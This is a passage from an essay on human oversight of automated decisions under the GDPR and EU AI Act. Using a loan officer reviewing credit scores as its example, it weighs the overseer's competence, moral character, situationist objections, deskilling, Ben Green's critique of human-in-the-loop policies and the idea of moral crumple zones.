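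Competence makes all three conditions more likely, but it cannot guarantee them. An excellent loan officer with 80 files left at five o'clock no longer has time to understand each case, and perhaps lacks the concentration. A bank that assesses only its officers' qualifications will miss this, so the "support" that Article 26 requires matters as much as competence.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets these three conditions is also morally responsible for the result. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight of a drone that crashed, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. Those without a choice may have known just as much, but the result suggests an organisation that takes away its overseers' choices cannot expect them to keep feeling responsible.

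### Cost, credentials and lost skill

Competent overseers are expensive and may be hard to find. Levitina accepts that a lack of money or staff could prevent organisations from doing what she proposes, and that without a legal mandate many will do only the minimum. Organisations can save money by sending overseers only the cases that need them. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring tool that could exclude from review the applicants whom the system has obviously assessed fairly. If a bank with 50,000 applications a year sent 5,000 of them to well-trained officers for half an hour each, it would need 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time employees. Spending ten minutes on every application would take five employees.

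This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but no human considers the files of the other 45,000 applicants, so any refusals among them are automated decisions and need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The bank also has to check that its filter doesn't miss the files with the worst errors. If a bank can't afford anyone able to review a system's decisions, that may be a reason not to use the system for them.

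Another objection is that organisations will collect credentials, which are easier to check than ability. Even experience does not guarantee ability. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. This is a good argument against relying on diplomas, but Levitina asks for regular assessment of how overseers perform. DLA Piper reports that the EDPS's checklist, too, goes beyond credentials by including training with realistic scenarios. The bank could shortlist candidates by their qualifications, then use tests to decide who stays in the job.

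Even someone who passes the test may get worse with time. An officer who once decided 20 applications a day unaided but has spent the last five years confirming scores will probably have lost some of the skill that justified the appointment. New officers may never acquire it. Attention can decline as well. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to other work, and if nothing bad happens for a while, the overseer may develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

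Regular practice is the obvious way to preserve the skills that automation erodes. A bank could have officers decide some live applications without the score, but those applicants might get worse decisions. Using closed files from previous years avoids that problem, and the bank already knows which of its borrowers repaid. It still takes working time, however, so the bank must spend part of what it saves through automation on this practice.

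### How much competence is necessary

Article 26 does not define "necessary" competence. Sterz and colleagues also use vague words such as "sufficient" in their own definition, and they defend this because someone overseeing a factory robot and someone overseeing university admissions need different knowledge. Yet they criticise Article 14(4) as vague and call it a loose collection of items. These positions can be consistent, because they object partly to the article's mix of very specific measures, such as a stop button, and very general ones. A bank that wants to know whether its officers qualify will get little help from either Article 26 or the definition by Sterz and colleagues.

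Spain's AI supervisory agency has published more detailed guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, and the 2026 amendments require the Commission's guidelines to cover Article 26 too. The technical standards that should supply the details are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Meanwhile, Levitina's job descriptions offer a partial solution. If the bank has to write down what its officers must know and how it tests them, a regulator can ask whether the list is reasonable and whether the officers meet it, even though the law contains no such list.

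### When the software is better than the officer

Organisations often introduce a system because they expect it to outperform their experts. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that the people whose imperfections the system is meant to overcome then become its overseers. The EDPS adds that overseers who feel underqualified may defer to the system's apparent expertise.

Officers would sometimes be right to defer to the software. Suppose the software is correct in 95 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, the officer alone in 85 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 185 of 1,000 files. The software will be right in about 142 of these and the officer in about 43. Even a skilled officer who overrides the software at every disagreement will therefore raise the bank's wrong decisions from 50 to 150.

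But overseers only have to recognise the particular cases in which the system is probably wrong, even if they are no better than it in general. The officer who learns that the missed instalments belong to another customer with the same name has information that the software lacked, and the software's 95 per cent record is weak evidence that it got that file right. Some systems can help by indicating how uncertain they are. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This has produced more accurate decisions for certain tasks.

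An overseer therefore needs a different kind of competence from someone who decides alone. The loan officer must know enough about lending and the software to tell a reason for overriding the score from a mere difference of opinion, and must have the restraint to leave the score alone when there is no such reason. As software takes in more of the information that officers now gather themselves, reasons to override will become rarer and harder to recognise.

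## The view that overseers must also be of good character

An officer can recognise a good reason to override a score and still not act on it. Levitina therefore wants organisations to set criteria for an overseer's moral character as well as for knowledge and competence. She wants overseers to notice and correct for their own prejudices, and to act with "integrity, prudence, impartiality, sound moral judgement, and benevolence". She does not claim that the GDPR or the AI Act already requires this. She lists the five qualities while discussing what fundamental rights impact assessments should cover, so someone would presumably have to assess them, but she does not define them or explain how to do so.

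### An able officer who does nothing

Suppose a loan officer opens the file of the woman who applied for €10,000 and got a low score. He sees that the missed instalments belong to another customer with the same name. He has the authority and the time to approve the loan. But his manager has been complaining about overrides, correcting the record would take several phone calls, and nobody is likely to check, so he confirms the refusal.

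This officer examined the case and found the error within minutes, so he is plainly competent. If the bank had planted the error as a test, it would learn that he had let it through. It would then probably train him to spot such errors, which he can already do.

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* gives a reason to think the officer lacks something other than skill. Aristotle holds that someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly in an art or craft, but worse in matters of practical wisdom, the capacity to deliberate well about how to act. A colleague who overlooked the duplicate name would be a worse credit analyst than this officer, but the bank could train the colleague and would have good reason not to trust the officer.

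Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. Cleverness deserves praise only if the goal is good. The officer wants a quiet month, and his knowledge of lending helps him get one by letting him write a plausible reason for the refusal.

Some philosophers think this contrast between virtue and skill is too sharp. Stichter argues in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* that people need motivation to become and remain experts, and that we can judge skilled performers partly by their commitment to the ends of their skill. On that view, the officer is not a fully expert overseer. This makes competence and character more alike, but an employer who tests only what officers know and can do would still miss whether they have that commitment.

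### Fitting intentions

Sterz and colleagues deal with such cases through the last of their four conditions for effective oversight, which is that overseers have fitting intentions. Intentions are fitting if they suit the overseer's role "or some other relevant standard". In practice, overseers must want to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other considerations, such as the interests of the system's users. The officer had power, knowledge and self-control, so he is morally responsible for the refusal, but his oversight was ineffective because he did not want to prevent the harm.

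Overseers can lack fitting intentions for very different reasons. One of their examples is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides outputs that rank people of colour highly. Another is a personnel manager whose employer has told him both to prevent unfairness in hiring and to invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, he cannot do both. He may be a thoroughly decent man, but his employer created the conflict by giving him both jobs and could remove it by giving one to somebody else.

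Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent of this condition in the AI Act, which regulates actions rather than private intentions. The EDPS nevertheless adopted the condition in its September 2025 guidance, which disclaims any legal interpretation. The EDPS describes fitting intentions as a "proactive commitment to address risks" that considers everyone affected, and expects overseers to strive for outputs that are fair, do not discriminate and cause no undue harm.

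The EDPS lists good character alongside expertise in the overseer's profile, but adds that intentions depend on pressures of time, cost and profit as well as on personal values. It does not want to make individual overseers solely responsible. Its main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments in which performance targets discouraged staff from reviewing debts properly. Its remedies, all of which an employer has to provide, are clear roles, ethical training, a workplace culture that values responsibility, and a say for workers and affected communities in how systems are designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

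### An intention, a duty and a trait

The EDPS and Sterz and colleagues ask for less than Levitina does, so they do not support her full claim. An overseer may have a fitting intention for only one case, and a duty belongs to the role, whoever fills it, whereas character consists of traits that last across cases and employers.

| | In the loan officer's case | Evidence a bank could use |
|---|---|---|
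| Intention | He wants to correct this refusal | What he did and the reasons he gave |
| Duty | His job description obliges him to correct wrongful refusals | The job description |
| Trait | He reliably corrects them, even when it costs him something and nobody is watching | His conduct over years and under varied conditions |

An officer can have the duty without intending to fulfil it. He can also correct a refusal because the applicant is his neighbour, and leave a stranger's refusal in place the next day. Aristotle observes that people who do just acts are not necessarily just, since they may act unwillingly or for some unrelated reason. The applicant gets her loan whatever the officer's motive, but character matters to the bank because it has to choose its officers before it knows which cases they will face, and it would like to know how they will handle them.

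Sterz and colleagues discuss one lasting trait, conscientiousness, which they think probably helps overseers but don't include in their definition. They use the word as psychologists do, to describe people who are self-disciplined, orderly and goal-directed, and who follow plans and social norms. Such a person is not necessarily good in Levitina's sense. In a bank that discourages overrides, a highly conscientious officer may avoid them in order to follow the bank's norms.

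Their account therefore supports the modest claim that an overseer must want to do the job. Levitina's conclusion also requires showing that people without certain stable virtues will not reliably want to do it, or will not do it well.

### What judges need

Legal philosophers have similarly argued that judges must be of good character. Solum's *Virtue Jurisprudence* (2003) developed a theory of judging that starts from the judge's character. His introduction for law students, also titled *Virtue Jurisprudence* (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004), begins with vices that hardly anyone would accept in a judge: stupidity, foolishness, corruption, cowardice and a hot temper. Avoiding them requires the corresponding virtues. A courageous judge, for instance, is willing to risk career and reputation for justice.

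Most of this carries over to lending. A corrupt officer takes favours, a foolish one fusses over trivial discrepancies, and a hot-tempered one punishes applicants for being rude on the phone. The officer who confirmed the wrongful refusal was a little cowardly, and perhaps lazy.

Solum also connects virtue with equity, which means departing from a rule because of the particular facts of a case. A justified override is often an act of equity. The score applies a general pattern to the woman, and the officer sees why it does not fit her. Aristotle thought this kind of perception came with experience. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light will do less for a patient's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Similarly, an officer may know that hardship can justify an exception but fail to notice that the person in front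 of him is suffering it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is about soldiers, also treats practical wisdom as the virtue for dealing with matters that don't reduce to rules.

A defender of competence could agree so far and call this perception a skill. But Aristotle goes further, holding that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because wickedness deceives people about the proper ends of action. The officer who distrusts people from a certain part of town probably thinks he is looking at risky applicants, not overriding good scores out of prejudice. His character has affected what he sees in the file before he decides anything, and even extensive training in credit analysis would not necessarily change that. This seems to be the best reason for treating character as more than an optional extra.

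Solum's more ambitious version defines the correct decision as the one a virtuous judge would characteristically make. *The Limits of Virtue Jurisprudence* (2003) accepts that judges need certain qualities of character, but argues from the requirements of due process that a judge's vice does not necessarily corrupt the decision. This argument is persuasive for lending, where a greedy officer who follows a fair procedure and refuses an applicant who plainly cannot repay has still made the right decision. Levitina needs only the weaker claim that bad character makes bad decisions more likely.

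### How other professions check

The law already screens some decision-makers for character. In England and Wales, the Constitutional Reform Act 2005 allows candidates to be selected as judges through the ordinary process only if the selecting body is satisfied that they are of good character. The body considers matters such as criminal convictions, insolvency and professional discipline. The regulator of solicitors makes similar checks before admitting anyone, and state bars in the United States run "character and fitness" inquiries. EU banking law requires directors of banks to be of good repute and to act with honesty, integrity and independence of mind.

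These checks mostly look for past misconduct. They can exclude someone who has committed fraud, but they do not measure benevolence and reveal little about who would stand up to a manager. They come close to covering Solum's short list of vices but cover far less of Levitina's list of virtues.

Besides being screened for character, judges have secure tenure and protected pay, they must stand aside when they have an interest in a case, and higher courts can correct their mistakes. Unlike a judge who annoys the government, a loan officer who annoys a manager may lose their job. The comparison shows that requiring good character is neither odd nor unworkable. It also suggests that a bank that adopted the screening without the other safeguards would be adopting only the easier part of the arrangement.

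### Moral skill and its loss

Even a well-chosen overseer may become less fit for the role through moral deskilling, which Brian Patrick Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Shannon Vallor, the philosopher who developed the idea, argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) that autonomous weapons could have this effect on soldiers, and that the risk remains significant even if a human stays "on the loop" to supervise the weapons.

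The same could happen to loan officers. Officers who interviewed applicants had to decide every day whether a story was credible and whether a hardship deserved an exception, but officers who confirm scores rarely do. If good judgement comes from practice, as Aristotle thought, automation removes the practice that overseers need for the few cases in which their judgement matters.

Hovd (2023) argues in *Tools of war and virtue* that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. For example, a bank that has closed its branches and deleted the "exceptions" form can no longer make exceptions, however wise its remaining staff are. The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies.

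There is little evidence to decide between them. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. Moral deskilling is plausible, but it remains mostly untested among loan officers.

### Practising moral judgement

If people can lose moral skill, perhaps they can also train it. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) tried this with three groups in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*. Their moral exercises draw on how early monastic communities reached decisions, with private reflection followed by attentive listening. They aim to develop participants' judgement rather than tell them what is right.

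| Participants | Time | System under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan | Half a day in July 2024 | The company's own AI assistant for searching internal documents |
| 20 researchers and professionals at an AI ethics workshop in Germany | 90 minutes in July 2024 | A fictional university's AI tutor |
| 15 students at a German university | 90 minutes in December 2024 | A chatbot offering academic, career and emotional support |

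Working alone, participants first thought about the system, wrote down what the organisation should do about its risks, and chose the recommendation that mattered most to them. They then sat in a circle and read their notes aloud without comment while everyone else wrote down what they heard. Afterwards, each person picked a recommendation by someone else. Only the company's employees had time for the last stage, in which small groups discussed and ranked the recommendations. The employees were also the only group to fill in a questionnaire.

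The employees rated the exercise an average of 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness, and all of them fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. The company used a report of the results in developing its assistant. The workshop participants, who were discussing a tool that would never affect them, tended to rely on stock phrases such as "human in the loop", which Crafa and Scantamburlo read as a possible sign that they were only partly engaged. Exercises for overseers should therefore probably use cases from their own work.

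The pilots provide little evidence about character, though. None of the exercises involved reviewing automated decisions about individuals. The researchers moderated the sessions themselves, had no comparison group, and did not measure how participants behaved afterwards. They acknowledge that the effect on people is difficult to express or measure. They also say that virtue emerges gradually from habitual practice, which an afternoon is too short to provide.

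Two remarks by participants are more revealing than the scores. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. The discussion may have broadened the student's view, or it may have taught the student to go along with others, which is a bad habit for an overseer. Someone at the company wrote that ethical ways of working are often at odds with "the way we do business", and had hoped for an unfiltered conversation about that. A bank could run a better test by training half its officers in this way and then planting errors that are easy to see but tiresome to correct.

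### Seminarians in a hurry

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris doubt that people have the kind of character Levitina asks for. They are known as situationists because they hold that circumstances predict behavior better than traits do. Harman suggested in 1999 that there may be no character traits in the ordinary sense. In his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, Doris accepted that people have narrow traits, such as honesty about money among friends, but denied that broad honesty or compassion is common.

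Critics of this view rely on experiments in social psychology. In one of the best known, published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students one at a time to another building to give a talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were just on time and 10 per cent of those who were late. Whether the talk was about the parable of the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. The sample was small, but an employer who read this study would have reason to give overseers more time before trying to recruit people of better character.

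Doris also cites honesty tests that Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave to thousands of American schoolchildren in the 1920s. A child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely to cheat or lie in another. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23.

Defenders of character can reasonably reply to that figure that averages over many acts are a much steadier measure than a single act. If behavior in any two situations correlates at 0.23, the standard formula gives a correlation between two averages of nine situations each of (9 × 0.23) ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.23), or about 0.73. A loan officer makes thousands of decisions, so even a weak disposition to be honest could matter over a year.

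Averaging behaviour over many observations does more to defend the theory of character than to help a bank assess an applicant. A bank that interviews a candidate and calls two referees has far fewer than nine observations of how the person behaves when honesty is against their interests. An average is also a poor guide to what an officer will do on the unusual occasion when a manager pressures them. Another common reply is that true virtue is rare, so experiments on ordinary people cannot refute it. That may well be right, but the bank has to fill its vacancies with ordinary people.

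Situationism is therefore a strong objection to relying on selecting overseers for good character, but a much weaker one to the claim that overseers need fitting intentions. It also gives organisations a reason to arrange the work so that ordinary people will have those intentions. The legal scholar Johann Laux draws a similar lesson from democratic theory and would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail.

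### Tests of virtue

A character test would have the same base-rate problem as software that flags likely defaulters. If only one candidate in twenty would knowingly let wrongful refusals stand, most of the people excluded by a test as accurate as that software would have done the job honestly. Real tests may be less accurate, because candidates have an incentive to give the answers the employer wants.

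Vague criteria also leave room for prejudice. In *Konigsberg v. State Bar of California* (1957), the US Supreme Court warned that a requirement of good moral character can be "a dangerous instrument for arbitrary and discriminatory denial" of the right to practise law. The applicant in that case had refused to answer questions about his political associations. Even criteria based on a respectable philosophical theory can be discriminatory. Aristotle thought that young men lacked the experience needed for practical wisdom, but a bank that rejected young candidates for this reason would probably face a claim of age discrimination.

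An employer that took the requirement seriously might also pry into candidates' debts, friendships or posts on social media. If it used software to score their integrity and automatically rejected the low scorers, the hiring of overseers would itself involve automated decisions.

Levitina's supporters can avoid most of this by assessing conduct at work instead of the whole person. A bank can check whether an officer declares conflicts of interest, gives the same reasons for similar cases, and corrects errors even when doing so is inconvenient. Officers can see this evidence and respond to it. But these checks assess behaviour, so someone who behaves well only because the bank is checking would pass them.

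### Whose virtues count

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* lists the traditional military virtues as courage, loyalty, honour, discipline, integrity and respect, and adds that restraint, compassion and mercy are increasingly important. Only integrity also appears by name in Levitina's list. Loyalty is an awkward quality in an overseer, since the officer who confirmed the wrongful refusal could call himself loyal to his manager. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) sets a higher standard still, describing oversight as "an adaptive function of consciousness and moral reasoning", but a personnel department could not use this as a criterion.

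Legal Theory Lexicon distinguishes between thin and thick theories of virtue. A thin theory includes only qualities that almost everyone accepts, while a thick theory adds qualities that depend on a contested view of what good decisions are. Almost everyone agrees that an overseer should not be corrupt, so that requirement is thin. Benevolence looks thicker. A benevolent officer might approve a loan that the woman badly needs but cannot repay, or refuse her one that she could just about afford, to spare her the worry.

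Benevolence can also conflict with impartiality, as when an officer makes an exception for an applicant with a moving story but not for a shy one in the same position. Solum's definition of judicial impartiality as "even-handed sympathy for those affected by adjudication" combines the two quite well. The officer may be moved by the story, but must then ask which other applicants are in the same position.

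Even "integrity" may mean different things to different writers. Solum uses it to mean respect for the law and concern for its coherence, though Legal Theory Lexicon concedes that some theorists would consider such a judge obsessed with consistency. Levitina may only mean honesty. A bank could reasonably adopt a minimal version of her list (honesty, impartiality and enough courage to report an error) and leave the rest open to debate. It would lose some of her ideal, but officers would know what the bank expected of them.

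### Whether duties and incentives would do

Perhaps the law can get the same results without mentioning character. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already requires most bank employees to act with integrity and treat customers fairly, and can penalise those who do not. Because these are duties, an officer can fulfil them whatever their motive, including to earn a bonus.

Incentives work best against repeated neglect. Suppose the bank re-examines a random 10 per cent of past decisions, and an officer lets 20 wrongful refusals stand in a year. The chance that the sample misses all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If he lets only one stand, the chance that the sample misses it is 90 per cent. Each applicant is harmed by a single wrongful refusal, and an officer who thinks only about penalties has little reason to correct it.

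The bank also cannot easily tell an error that the officer saw and ignored from one that he missed. If it punishes both, it treats honest mistakes as misconduct, and officers may start overriding sound scores to be safe. But officers have no incentive to correct the errors they see if it punishes neither. Character would be most useful here, where officers have to do the right thing unobserved. The bank could rely on it less by re-examining more files, which is easier than finding virtuous staff.

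### Asking courage of the badly paid

Overseers are often not well-paid professionals. The EDPS points out that many content moderators work for subcontractors in poor conditions. Asking these workers to also be prudent and benevolent, without changing anything else, would be unfair and probably useless. It would also give the organisation a convenient explanation when something went wrong. The EDPS warns against making overseers scapegoats and compares this to blaming air crashes on "pilot error", which can hide poor training and bad design.

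Courage is the clearest example, because reversing a decision takes more of it when a job is insecure. A judge with secure tenure risks little by reversing a wrong decision, but an overseer on a monthly contract may risk losing the income that pays their rent, and may reasonably think that a stranger's loan application is not worth that risk.

Levitina suggests supplementing overseers' virtue with whistle-blower protection, safeguards against retaliation and anonymous channels for reporting problems, so that workers who challenge a system need not fear for their jobs. The EDPS adds stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours. These measures reduce the courage the work requires, and an organisation can introduce them without judging anyone's character. If an officer still lets wrongful refusals stand when he has time, security and his manager's support, the bank has much better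 grounds for concluding that he is at fault.

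## The view that human intervention cannot be relied on

Even if a bank gives its loan officers authority, time, training and secure contracts, and chooses honest people for the job, their reviews may not improve its decisions. Ben Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this should be expected. Green concludes from research on how people work with automated advice that they cannot reliably provide the oversight lawmakers require. Green also thinks that requiring human oversight does harm, because it makes faulty systems look safe to use.

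### Forty-one policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend a human role when public authorities use algorithms. They consist of 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "oversight" to mean human intervention in individual cases.

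| What the document emphasises | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Keeping human discretion | 14 | Canada's federal directive, under which a human must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The Working Party's guidelines are among the seven that call for meaningful input. None of the seven defines the term precisely, but Green finds three expectations in them:

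- Overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, which takes both competence and the authority to override it.
- They must understand how the algorithm works and reaches its outputs.
- They must not depend on it, and must consider all the information relevant to the decision.

The AI Act's rules for overseers, which Green read in their 2021 proposed form, address much the same matters. The objection therefore applies to the requirement that overseers be competent as well as to the narrow test of authority and examination.

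### Why Green thinks people fall short

In most high-stakes settings, people can already disagree with the algorithm. American judges, for example, can ignore a risk score and often do. According to the studies Green cites, judges in several jurisdictions mostly did so to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

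Green reports that explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and that people who can see how a model works may become worse at noticing its errors. Yet policymakers hope that explanations and transparency will help overseers understand the system.

People also find it hard to judge independently of an algorithm, since automation bias persists even after they are trained and told to check the output. Those who do not simply follow the algorithm may still think differently because of it. In experiments, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A loan officer who never defers to the score might still read an applicant's letter for signs of default and pay less attention to the hardship it describes.

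Green thinks better training and design can only partly solve these problems, because it is harder for staff to check the predictions of a system that outperforms them than to make predictions themselves, which was their original job.

The evidence better supports the claim that human oversight usually fails than the claim that it cannot work. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also accepts that how far oversight can improve is an open empirical question, which researchers have begun to answer with experiments on error detection.

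### How a safeguard can protect a faulty system

Suppose critics object that a welfare authority's software is inaccurate and inflexible, and the authority replies that a caseworker always makes the final decision. Many people will then stop listening to the critics. But if the caseworker cannot in fact correct the software, the problems they objected to remain.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. The court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them,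 and judges have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any.

Similarly, the Austrian Public Employment Service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

Like the EDPS, Green would improve or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. Even perfect review would not help if it were wrong to use the algorithm at all. For example, if an officer caught every false match in a facial recognition system, the surveillance would continue, and opponents would find it harder to argue against.

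Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, argues that the EU policy documents promoting human oversight of AI did not reflect earlier research on its shortcomings. She also warns that once oversight becomes part of legal procedure, it is harder to question whether it works at all. The AI Act has since made human oversight a legal duty.

Green supports the claim about legitimacy with examples, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the human safeguard. The Wisconsin court might have excluded COMPAS, or it might have let judges follow it without any warning. The claim is most convincing where officials admit that a system is faulty and cite human oversight as their reason for using it anyway.

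### Evidence before adoption

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which moves the main check from the individual case to the decision to adopt the system. A public authority would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the role it proposes for humans. It could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved the justification.

The authority would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. Whether other uses are acceptable depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

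| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | Humans decide, mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

Checking whether someone has reached pension age requires almost no discretion, but deciding whether an illness excuses a missed deadline requires a lot. An algorithm counts as trustworthy for a task if it has passed rigorous and open tests of accuracy and fairness for that task. The tests should be stricter when errors do more harm.

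If people will work with the algorithm, the authority must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the system. The authority would keep monitoring after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. For the public review, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Departments must first publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting.

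Green's view resembles that of Lazcoz and de Hert, who also want organisations to prove that intervention works. But Green presumes that it does not work until an authority shows otherwise, and leaves the decision to an outside body.

Proving that review works could require a large trial. If review reduced wrong decisions from 5 to 4 per cent, a trial comparing reviewed with unreviewed files would need about 6,700 files in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A small authority might not have that many cases. Public approval may not prevent unfairness either, since a council may approve an unfair system if it affects only an unpopular group, such as people suspected of benefit fraud. A private bank has no council to approve its system, although a financial regulator could perhaps do so.

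Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024) questions human-in-the-loop rules for almost the opposite reason. Lobel cites evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport, and finds it puzzling that lawmakers still want to require a human there. Both Lobel and Green deny that adding a person automatically makes a decision safer. Green would often respond by not using the algorithm, while Lobel concentrates on when the law should leave the human out. They would disagree much less about a simple decision made by a well-tested system, which Green would also largely automate.

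### Strengths that do not add up

Combining a person with a machine can as easily produce the weaknesses of both as the strengths of both. People slow the machine down and make it less consistent, while its speed leaves them too little time to consider the context. The combination can also fail in new ways, such as through a confusing display or a botched handover. Lawmakers often expect only the strengths, reasoning that machines are fast and consistent and that people understand context. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

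Human intervention in a self-driving car can come too late to help. People are better than software at dealing with strange debris on the road, which is a reason to hand them control when it appears, but they need time to react. US regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before impact, too late for any driver to respond.

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely explain what the human is supposed to do. They distinguish nine roles: corrective, resilience, justificatory, dignitary, accountability, stand-in, friction, "warm body" and interface. A single loan officer might have to correct the score, give reasons for a refusal, treat the applicant with respect, answer for the result and slow the process down. Crootof and colleagues do not argue for or against delegating decisions to algorithms, and say they generally cannot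 agree on it.

These roles can conflict because an officer who must answer for mistakes may find it safer to follow the score than to correct it. Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators specify the role and then regulate the human and the machine as one system, as they already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For a bank, that would mean rules about the officer's screen design and workload as well as the officer's presence.

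### The person nearest the failure

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame whoever was operating it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human who had limited control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators shut off pumps that were cooling the core. Newspapers blamed human error, but a valve had also jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage. Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot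 disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and said much less about the sensors. Airbus already knew the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

A case from Detroit is closer to automated decisions about individuals. Police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. Green reports that the three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the police investigation. The chief noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline, but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. That error rate should have made the investigators more careful, and Green accepts that they could have been more thorough. But the chief and the companies had put the system into use, and Green holds them more responsible.

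Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. As a counterexample, she cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Errors in lending or benefits also tend to emerge slowly, so the press may be less likely to single out a loan officer than a pilot. The bank itself could still blame the officer, whose name is on the refusal.

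### Whether better overseers attract more blame

Levitina would have a bank document its officers' qualifications, duties and character. If an officer then misses a serious error, the documents will describe a capable and trustworthy person who had the power to prevent it, and the bank can say that it did everything right. The character requirement could make this worse, because people usually see an untrained officer's error as a mistake but may see the same error as a moral failing if the bank had vouched for the officer's diligence and courage.

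A moral crumple zone forms when people are blamed for a system's failures despite having limited control over it. If training helps an officer find errors, the officer gains control and deserves some of the blame for missing them. Requirements increase misplaced blame only when they raise expectations of the overseer more than they raise the overseer's control. A half-day course and a certificate would probably do this, but a year's experience, more time for each file and protection from retaliation probably would not.

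A bank that tests its reviews also has evidence in its officers' favour. Suppose well-trained officers catch 80 per cent of planted errors, and the software makes 50 mistakes a month. About ten mistakes will get past the officers even when they all work as well as the bank expects. If the bank knows this and keeps the system, it has accepted those ten errors, and it would be unfair to discipline an officer just for signing one of them.

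Green proposes a similar limit. Operators should not be completely immune, but their accountability should depend on whether the algorithm was fit to use and whether people could reasonably be expected to oversee it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) analyses how such arrangements fail technically and reaches a compatible conclusion. Because the failures often lie outside the human's control, it recommends that the law assign responsibility according to the type of arrangement and avoid "scapegoating". Levitina's job descriptions could help if they recorded the overseer's limits as well as duties, including the number of files per day and the share of errors the bank expects the officer to miss.

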